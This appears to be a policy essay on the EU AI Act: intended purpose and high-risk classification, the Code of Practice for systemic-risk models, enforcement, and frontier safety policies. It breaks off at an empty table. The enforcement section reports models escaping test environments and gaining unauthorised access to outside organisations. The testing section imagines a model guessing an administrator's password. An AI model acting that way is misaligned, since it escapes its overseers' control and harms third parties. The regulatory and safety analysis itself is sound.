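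The duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion can therefore keep a developer's system out of the high-risk class and also free the developer from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would have the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

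Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A software firm that wants to build a CV ranker on another company's model can negotiate this before it starts, but a manager with a standard subscription to a chat assistant usually has nobody to negotiate with.

### The dispute over general-purpose systems

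The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes made by the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

The Council's earlier text, agreed in December 2022, took a different approach. A general-purpose system that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would adapt later. A provider could have avoided these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it would not have applied if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system. A provider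 that learned of misuse would also have had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

While the Council was still working on its text, industry groups led by BSA, a software trade association, issued a joint statement opposing high-risk duties for general-purpose AI. They argued that such duties would abandon the Act's risk-based approach, in which obligations depend on a high-risk use. The argument has some merit, since a developer that doesn't know how its system will be used can't choose sensible thresholds for testing. But accepting it would let the assistant with a vaguely stated purpose keep its advantage over the CV ranker.

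Boine and Rolnick made a more fundamental criticism. Their paper's subtitle likens trying to fit general-purpose systems into the Act to putting a square peg in a round hole. Their point that systems can also do harm outside high-stakes uses is a problem for both the Council's exemption and the industry's position. A developer could honestly exclude hiring, credit and every other listed use, and still sell an assistant that encourages some users to harm themselves.

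The final Act, published in July 2024, contains neither the Council's general duty nor its exemption. Lawmakers gave providers of general-purpose models separate duties and made a finished system's risk class depend on its intended purpose. They didn't explain what that purpose would be for an assistant that can be used for any task. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) observed that the concept "sits oddly" with such systems and reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies.

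### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, covers all the material in which a provider describes its system, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documents. If this material presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system would be high-risk. The Commission singles out uses that the system can perform and that a provider could reasonably have predicted.

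Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, concludes that contractual exclusions without "coherent operational substance" will not protect providers. This goes slightly further than the draft guidelines, which concern how a provider presents its system and don't expressly require the system to refuse excluded requests.

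Under the Council's 2022 text, an exclusion would have failed if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. Paragraph 12 is easier on providers in this respect, because a consistent exclusion appears to work even if the provider expects some customers to ignore it.

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft allows a foreseeable use to become part of the intended purpose, while two paragraphs earlier the draft places foreseeable misuse outside that purpose by definition. Critics could object that this blurs the line between intended use and misuse, but the two paragraphs are consistent if misuse means going beyond limits that the provider has set. If a provider sets no limits, its customers have none to exceed, so it has to answer for their high-risk uses as intended ones. This would fill a gap in the impact assessments discussed earlier, in which a developer with no stated purpose could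 leave the misuse row almost empty.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The compliance software company Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the text as a draft in early September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. It is too early to know whether the final version will keep paragraph 12.

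Even so, a developer would be unwise to ignore paragraph 12, because the Commission wrote it and will also enforce the high-risk rules for many of the best-known chat assistants. Under the July amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions.

### A manager who ranks job applicants

Suppose a company gives its staff a general-purpose chat assistant made by an outside developer. A manager pastes in the CVs of 40 applicants for one job and asks the assistant to rank them.

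Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that tools that score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, while tools that only organise the data in CVs or detect duplicates may not be. If the manager had only asked for a table of each applicant's previous jobs, the use might not have been high-risk. But the ranking affects who gets an interview, and the use would still be high-risk even if the manager read the top ten CVs personally.

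Who counts as the provider depends on what the developer has written. The table applies the draft guidelines to three invented sets of materials.

| The developer's materials | Class of the assistant when sold | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| They offer "an assistant for any task at work" and exclude nothing | High-risk | The developer |
| The terms of service forbid use in hiring, but an advertisement shows a manager shortlisting applicants | High-risk | The developer |
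| Every document limits the assistant to drafting, summarising and coding, and excludes hiring and all other high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Probably the employer |

With the first set of materials, the employer is only a deployer, because the manager used the assistant for one of its purposes. The developer should have tested how the assistant ranks applicants before selling it, and told employers about any weaknesses it found.

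The result is the same with the second set. The manager may have broken the contract, which could matter in a dispute between the two companies. But the developer has advertised the use that its terms forbid, so under paragraph 12 the prohibition doesn't keep the assistant out of the high-risk class.

With the third set, the developer has done what the Commission asks. If the ranking changes the assistant's intended purpose, Article 25 makes the employer the provider. The duties would fall on the company rather than the manager, because the manager uses the assistant under the company's authority. Bertuzzi warned of significant risk for companies that fail to track how their staff use AI, and this employer could become a provider without its legal department knowing.

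It's less clear that one afternoon's ranking changes a product's purpose. The employer could argue that its manager misused the assistant and the purpose stayed the same. That argument would be much weaker if the personnel department had written a standard ranking prompt and told every manager to use it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

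Neither outcome is satisfactory. If the employer's argument succeeds, nobody has a provider's duties, even though the assistant has ranked 40 people for a job. If it fails, the employer must carry out the whole Article 9 process for a system it didn't build, and the developer can refuse to help. If the employer found out what the manager was doing, its sensible choice would be to stop using the assistant for hiring and buy a hiring product instead, and the law would then have worked.

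### Whether the user defines the purpose

The law firm DLA Piper argues that the user, not the developer, defines a multi-purpose assistant's intended purpose by deciding what to use it for. An organisation that chooses a high-risk use may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The firm considers the draft guidelines largely compatible with this view, but accepts that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes.

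There are good reasons for putting the duty on the user. The employer knows the job, the applicants and how much weight the ranking will carry, and the developer knows none of this. Article 25 also gives the argument some support, because it expressly covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when someone changes their purpose. This suggests that lawmakers expected many such systems to start outside the high-risk class.

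But Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider", as specified in the provider's own information, including its sales material. On DLA Piper's reading, a developer's promise of help with any task would have no legal effect. The passage in Article 25 is also consistent with the Commission's reading, because it still applies to assistants whose developers have properly excluded high-risk uses. The Commission therefore has the better argument when a developer advertises its product for everything.

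Its argument is weaker when a developer says very little. A developer that offers a bare text box with no description has arguably not specified any use, whereas one that uses a slogan such as "for any task" has specified a very broad one. Unlike the ISO/IEC definition of intended use, the EU definition has no fallback for a supplier that gives no information. A court might hesitate to treat silence as a specification.

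The duty can also be shared between the developer and the employer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes allocating duties by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. In the example, the developer controls the model, can foresee that managers will rank applicants, and earns the subscription fee. The employer controls the hiring decision and saves time. Both would have duties under these principles, which fits the facts better than trying to identify a single party that defined the purpose.

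### Whether almost every assistant becomes high-risk

The opposite complaint is that the Commission's reading covers too much. Smith (2026) observes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that paragraph 12 changes assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the draft guidelines as a whole significantly broaden the practical scope of the high-risk rules.

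An assistant offered for any task would be high-risk for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. Its provider would need suitable tests and safeguards for each use, even if most customers only wanted help with emails. Small developers would find this especially hard.

However, "almost every assistant" overstates the law's reach, because a developer can leave the high-risk class by consistently excluding high-risk uses. Most developers would probably do this if they otherwise had to meet the full requirements for every listed use. If every assistant carried the same exclusions, employers would often become the responsible party, much as DLA Piper suggests. Paragraph 12 would have made marketing more honest, but its effect on job applicants would depend on whether customers respected the exclusions.

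A developer can also exclude some uses and support others, for example by excluding hiring and credit scoring but testing its assistant properly for marking exams. In practice, paragraph 12 is useful mainly because it pushes a developer to go through the listed high-risk uses and decide on each one, which is much more manageable than predicting everything people might do with a model.

The rule can do little about uses that nobody has thought of. Annex III lists uses that lawmakers already know to be risky. A dangerous new use that falls outside both routes wouldn't make an assistant high-risk, even if the developer advertised it. The European Commission will review the list each year and can add uses, subject to certain conditions, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

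EU lawmakers took another approach to sexual images in the July 2026 amendments, banning the sale of AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council regulation, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

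Under this ban, even a well-drafted exclusion isn't enough to protect a provider, because the test concerns what the system produces and what the provider has done to prevent it. The same approach would be harder to apply to hiring. There is little legitimate reason to use an image generator to undress a real person, but people ordinarily want an assistant to compare documents. A developer could make its assistant refuse to rank CVs, but a manager might get round this by calling them "profiles", and the refusal would also hinder an applicant who wanted to compare two drafts of their own CV.

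### The postponed start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. According to the European Parliament, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

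Systems already on the market get further relief. In general, an assistant on sale before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules for listed uses only if its design changes significantly after that date. Many assistants will probably lose this protection quickly, because developers revise them often. But a developer could argue that a new underlying model, or a new ability to read attached files, was not a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

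## Assessing large-scale harm across uses: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and they don't depend on a model's intended purpose. Developers of the most capable models must work out what large-scale harm their models could cause, whoever uses them, and write down their assumptions about how the models will be used.

For some harms, a developer can estimate the risk without knowing its users' jobs or countries, or which products they use to reach the model. Suppose that 100 million people have access to a model that gives workable help with a biological weapon, and that one person in 50 million would both want such a weapon and be able to make it with that help. The expected number of such people among the users is two, and the chance that there is at least one is about 86 per cent.

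The figure of one in 50 million is still an assumption about use. If the true figure were one in 5 billion, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. Writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it and the developer notice when it is no longer true.

Supporters can also argue that only the upstream developer is able to do this work. A small software firm has no weapons experts and usually can't test a version of the model without its safeguards. The upstream developer has the experts and the access, and one good assessment serves every product that other firms build on the model.

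### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the firms and people who build on the model or use it.

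Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. 10,000 chips each performing 10^15 useful operations a second would pass that threshold in less than 12 days. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

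The presumption is convenient because a developer can calculate the amount of computation before anyone uses the model. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. For instance, a developer can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and get similar abilities with far less computation. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and one of its criteria is reach, which the Act presumes to be high when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Use therefore has some influence on which models belong in the class, although this criterion covers only the number of business users and not what they do with the model.

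Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have only the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53. They don't have to test for dangerous abilities or estimate how much harm their models could do under these provisions. If thousands of clinics used a symptom checker built on a small model for triage, the model's developer might have no duty to assess that use unless the Commission classified the model as having systemic risk. The high-risk rules could make the symptom checker's maker responsible, but only once they apply.

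### From a list of risks to scenarios

Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how companies that sign the code should assess and reduce systemic risk. Providers can comply with the Act in other ways, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of older ones have until August 2027, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

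Signatories carry out the full procedure at least once before putting a model on the market. They also run lighter tests during development, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computation.

If a model were very good at finding flaws in software, a bank could use it to repair its own systems, a student could use it to learn, and a criminal group could use it to break into hospitals. Before release, the developer wouldn't know how many users of each kind there would be.

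Under Measure 2.1, the developer first lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on what it knows about similar models, including past incidents. It then looks at the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Cyberattacks would probably count because a small group could repeat one attack against hundreds of hospitals before anyone fixed the flaw. The developer must also include four risks that the Code specifies for every signatory.

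Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes risk scenarios, which describe how the model could cause a particular harm. For example, a scenario might describe a criminal group connecting the model to network-scanning tools, finding a flaw in a popular appointment-booking program, and locking the patient records of 50 hospitals. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate.

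Scenarios fill in the missing first step of risk management with an imagined context of use. The developer can then assess the criminal group's attack as if it were a known use, with a user, a task, a setting and a set of tools. But the scenarios cover only what their writers think of. A team that considered only criminals could overlook a bank employee who asks the model to repair a payment system and accidentally brings it down.

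### Testing for abilities that nobody listed

Before designing its tests, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the model. Measure 3.1 suggests sources such as incident databases, market analyses, and interviews with experts and members of the public. The developer can learn a lot about likely uses this way. For example, a few conversations with bank employees might have led it to add the payment system to the scenarios.

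Measure 3.2 then requires model tests that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Testers might give the flaw-finding model an ordinary task, such as tidying up a server, and watch what it does. If it guessed an administrator's password to finish the job, they would have found a hazard that no scenario had mentioned, and the developer could write a new scenario for it.

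Open-ended testing is the Code's best way to find uses and abilities that nobody has listed, but it can't show that none remain. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty testers working eight hours a day would put in 3,200 hours in that time. After release, a million people using the model for one minute each would put in more than 16,000 hours, and they would try things the testers had not considered.

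The Code also requires elicitation, the technical work of drawing out a model's full abilities so that tests don't understate them. Testers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If those people could retrain the model or connect it to better tools, the testers should do the same.

### Modelling and estimating the harm

Under Measure 3.3, the developer models each systemic risk by working out the paths from the model to the harm. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the result as a score such as "moderate", as a position on a grid, or as numerical ranges for probability and financial damage.

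The hospital scenario shows how much of this a developer can learn from tests. Suppose that 200 criminal groups try to use the model in a year, that 10 per cent of them get past its safeguards, and that 5 per cent of those carry out a serious attack:

Expected serious attacks a year = 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1

Testers can learn something about the 10 per cent by trying to get past the safeguards, and about the 5 per cent by attacking practice networks. But they can't use these tests to find out how many criminal groups will want to use the model. If 1,000 groups tried, the expected number of attacks would be five, but the test results would be the same however many tried.

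A developer could get a better figure from police reports or from misuse of its earlier models, but that figure would still be a forecast. Giving a number at least lets readers see what the developer assumed. If it recorded only that the risk was "moderate", they couldn't tell whether it had assumed 200 groups or 1,000.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets criteria in advance for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. These normally include risk tiers, levels defined mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For the flaw-finding model, the developer might define one tier as breaking into a poorly defended network without human help, and a higher tier as doing the same to a well-defended one. The developer also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.

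The developer has to apply a safety margin when it compares a model with its criteria. The margin allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate the model's abilities, and safeguards that people bypass. It also accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been, which gives a developer more guidance than the margin in the Berkeley profile.

For example, suppose a model reaches the higher tier if it can break into 50 per cent of well-defended practice networks, and it breaks into 40 per cent in tests. If the developer's earlier tests have understated its models' success rates by as much as 15 percentage points, the true figure could be 55 per cent, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the higher tier. A developer whose earlier tests were more accurate could justify a smaller margin.

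If a systemic risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 doesn't allow the developer to proceed until it has dealt with the risk. The developer can withhold the model, restrict access, or add safeguards, and must then repeat the assessment. This is firmer than NIST's framework, but each developer still writes its own risk tiers, so two companies could reach different decisions about very similar models. However, they have to justify those decisions to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge their reasoning.

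### Where assumptions about use come in

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues covers models, not finished AI systems, but under recital (b) an assessment should also include the reasonably foreseeable design of the systems around the model, the other software it may be built into, and the computing power available when people use it. A model that can run code and work on a problem for ten hours may be far more dangerous than the same model answering single questions.

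Appendix 1.3.3 lists many other contextual sources of risk, including the level of human oversight, the number of business customers and end-users, the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model, the vulnerability of the surroundings in which it could do harm, and the use of the model for something it isn't good at. In the triage example, several of these could be present at once if a patient relied on a chatbot while alone at home.

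The context also affects the tests, because testers should give the model the kinds of tools they expect it to have in use. They base this expectation on the products the developer is planning or considering, and on those other firms have built with similar models. The developer can leave out a known use of a similar model only if it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

Before release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the developer uses the report to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. Under Measure 7.2, the developer also gives a detailed justification for treating the systemic risks as acceptable and describes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These invented entries for the flaw-finding model show how the two measures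 work together.

| Assumption about use | Why the estimate depends on it | Condition under which the justification fails |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 criminal groups a year try to misuse the model | The expected number of attacks rises with the number of groups | Evidence points to many more groups |
| People can reach the model only through the developer's servers | The developer can filter every request | Someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere |
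| A person approves each action on a live network | The person can stop an attack or an accident | Customers start letting the model work unattended |

A developer that fills in the table honestly states which assumptions its safety case depends on. If a condition in the last column comes true, the developer has to reconsider its decision and update the report.

This only works if somebody can observe the condition. The developer may discover a theft quickly but could take months to learn that customers have stopped checking the model's actions. Those customers may not realise that the checks mattered. Signatories send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

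### The four specified risks and the wider list

Every signatory has to assess four specified systemic risks, listed in Appendix 1.4:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
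- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A developer must include all four of these risks, even any it considers remote. It must also set risk tiers for each of them, but for other systemic risks it can use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

Appendix 1.1 gives a much wider set of examples, including major accidents and harm to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. Signatories consider them when they compile their list, and then decide for themselves which risks are systemic for their model. If a developer concludes that harm to mental health is not a systemic risk, it doesn't have to write a scenario for it or estimate its likelihood.

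This division has a practical reason. Testers can learn something about a model's knowledge of weapons without knowing who will use the model. They would learn much less about its effects on mental health, because the effect of a conversation may depend on the user's age, state of mind and other support. Discrimination in hiring also depends heavily on the setting. The Code's firmest duties therefore cover risks that depend mostly on what the model can do, except perhaps for manipulation, which also depends greatly on the audience. Developers have much more freedom to decide that no assessment is needed for the harms that depend most on unknown uses.

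The 1,000 clinics described earlier are a difficult case. A flaw in one model was expected to injure ten patients across all of them, so the harm could certainly spread across the value chain. But weaker models also give wrong medical answers, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't "specific to" the most advanced abilities. A critic could reply that clinics trust the model with triage only because it is so capable. Samwald and colleagues list unreliability and a tendency to state falsehoods among the possible sources of systemic risk. A careful developer would therefore at least consider the clinics, but it's unclear whether the developer would have to do more.

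### Treating a new model as similarly safe

To reduce repeated testing of small variants, Appendix 2 allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must either have completed the full procedure with an acceptable result or have gone on sale before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

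The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. The model's scores on simple benchmarks for the risk must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. One benefit of qualifying is that the developer no longer needs independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk.

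The comparison assumes that people will use the new model in much the same way and on a similar scale. Suppose a new version of the flaw-finding model has the same benchmark scores as the old one but costs a tenth as much to run. If the lower price raised the number of criminal groups trying it from 200 to 1,000, the expected number of attacks would rise from one to five. The developer shouldn't use the shortcut if it has reasonable grounds to expect this. Because the benchmark scores don't reflect price, the developer would have to consider its effect separately.

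The allowance for older models is more generous, because a model that went on sale before July 2025 may never have gone through the Code's procedure. Its years of use are some evidence of safety, but much of that use may have been chat, while a new variant might work unattended with access to other software. The allowance is little help to developers of today's most capable models, because those models would score far above anything on sale in early 2025.

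### Whether the class fits a risk-based law

Most of the AI Act's requirements depend on what a system is for, but Article 55 applies because of what a model can do. The presumption in Article 51 depends only on how much computation was used to train the model. A critic can reasonably say that this regulates a technology instead of a risk. Industry groups made a similar complaint when lawmakers considered high-risk duties for general-purpose systems. For example, two companies could each train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and one could release its model to the public while the other sold its model to a few dozen vetted engineering firms. Both models would come under Article 55, even though far fewer people could misuse the second.

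The reply is that the class only determines who must assess risk, and the assessment covers both probability and severity. Samwald and colleagues also say that the depth of the work should be proportionate to the risk. The company with vetted customers could record that only a few dozen firms have access, which would lower its estimate of misuse. Waiting for a known use would also be a poor rule for biological weapons, because the first known use might be an attack.

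This reply is persuasive for the four specified risks, but less so for discrimination. A small model that ranks job applicants for thousands of employers could do more damage than a very large one that nobody uses for hiring. Training compute is a poor indicator of that difference, and the high-risk rules deal with it better.

Another criticism is that it is unclear what "systemic risk" covers. The definition uses several terms of degree, such as "significant" and "at scale", without giving figures. The phrase also has a different meaning in finance, where it usually refers to the risk that one institution's failure will spread to others. Under the Code, such a chain reaction is only a contributing characteristic, so a single catastrophic attack could qualify without one.

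The European Commission's July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, while the Code includes them only in its wider list. A signatory could follow the Code, decide that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, and then find that the Commission disagrees.

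Defenders of the broad definition can argue that a fixed list of risks would go out of date. The four specified risks give developers a firm minimum, and the broader wording leaves room for new ones. This is a sensible compromise, but companies that face large fines need a way to learn how the Commission interprets the broader wording. Published decisions would help, but there have been none so far.

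### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and more detailed procedures followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these procedures cover how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

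The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the subjects to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The most relevant to unknown uses is how developers monitor use after release. The Commission also wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators.

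If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself, order a company to take specific measures, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. In September, a spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

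The first major cases arose during the developers' own tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the European Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss models escaping control.

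The Commission later asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The developers chose the task, the tools and the supervision in these incidents, so no unexpected customer use was involved. That makes the failures harder to excuse, but it also creates a legal problem, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

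Article 55 partly supports the second view, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. In their voluntary code, Samwald and colleagues also define "use" to include use by the signatory itself, but the code can't extend the Act, and a court might decide that the duty begins only when a model goes on sale. If so, a developer would have no duty under Article 55 to protect outsiders from its own tests, even if it fully assessed the risks to its future customers.

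The Commission has not yet announced any finding that a provider broke these rules. Stanciuc reports that on 6 December it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

An open letter described by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include three civil-society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. This would require skilled staff. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Staff with access to a model could rerun a developer's tests and compare the scores, but they would find it much harder to check a forecast that 200 criminal groups will try to misuse the model.

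## Limits based on what a model can do: frontier safety policies

If a developer can show that its model would not help any criminal group, it doesn't have to forecast how many will try to misuse it. Several leading developers have built safety policies on this idea. They test whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, and promise stronger safeguards if it could. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared features.

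In its strongest form, the argument is that if a model can't help cause a catastrophe even when skilled testers push it to its limit, its context of use doesn't matter for that hazard. In the earlier formula for expected harm, if the chance of harm is zero in every context, the total is zero however many people use the model. Unlike most other safety arguments, this one covers uses nobody has thought of as firmly as listed ones, as long as the testers gave the model tools at least as good as those its users will have.

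The chance that a session contributes to a serious attack has to be extremely close to zero. If it were one in a billion and people ran ten billion sessions a year, we would expect ten attacks a year.

### From a severe harm to a release decision

A developer following a frontier safety policy starts with a harm, rather than with a use as in the standard risk management cycle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as threats to human existence.

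The developer then describes how someone could use the model to cause the harm. To attack people with a known biological weapon, for example, a group would have to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it. Many groups would fail because they lack practical laboratory skill, so the developer asks whether the model could make up for that lack.

Next, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice serve a similar purpose. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team developing new kinds of weapon could use it in place of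 one of the few hundred or so specialists such a project would otherwise need. Both thresholds include an assumption about the user, but neither depends on which product that person uses.

Testers then try to bring out the most the model can do, but a model may refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, which biologists wrote from their own unpublished methods. Astra scored about 48 per cent, or 63 per cent after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores were above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4 per cent, based on the results of 12 experts with PhDs. If the threshold had been 55 per cent, Astra would have exceeded it only after the adjustment. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse such requests.

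The developer should also leave a safety margin, as in the Berkeley profile and the Code, because a test only roughly approximates the real task. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra had to predict how mutations would affect a human protein. It scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI acknowledges that setting a threshold for this task is difficult, and nobody knows how much more a model that scored 0.50 would help someone build a weapon. Google DeepMind (2025) addresses this uncertainty partly by applying some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

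Finally, the developer applies safeguards or stops. Under its framework, OpenAI can't give customers a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a hazard until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also has to protect the model during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Anthropic has moved away from a firm promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it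 has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since one company's pause doesn't remove a hazard that a competitor's model also creates. But following that reasoning makes the threshold less useful to outsiders, because a regulator who learns that a model has crossed it can no longer infer that Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall short of its own recommendations.

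### Three policies compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their policies since first publishing them in 2023 or 2024. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but no replacement for the April 2025 version seems to have appeared by early December. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

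| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
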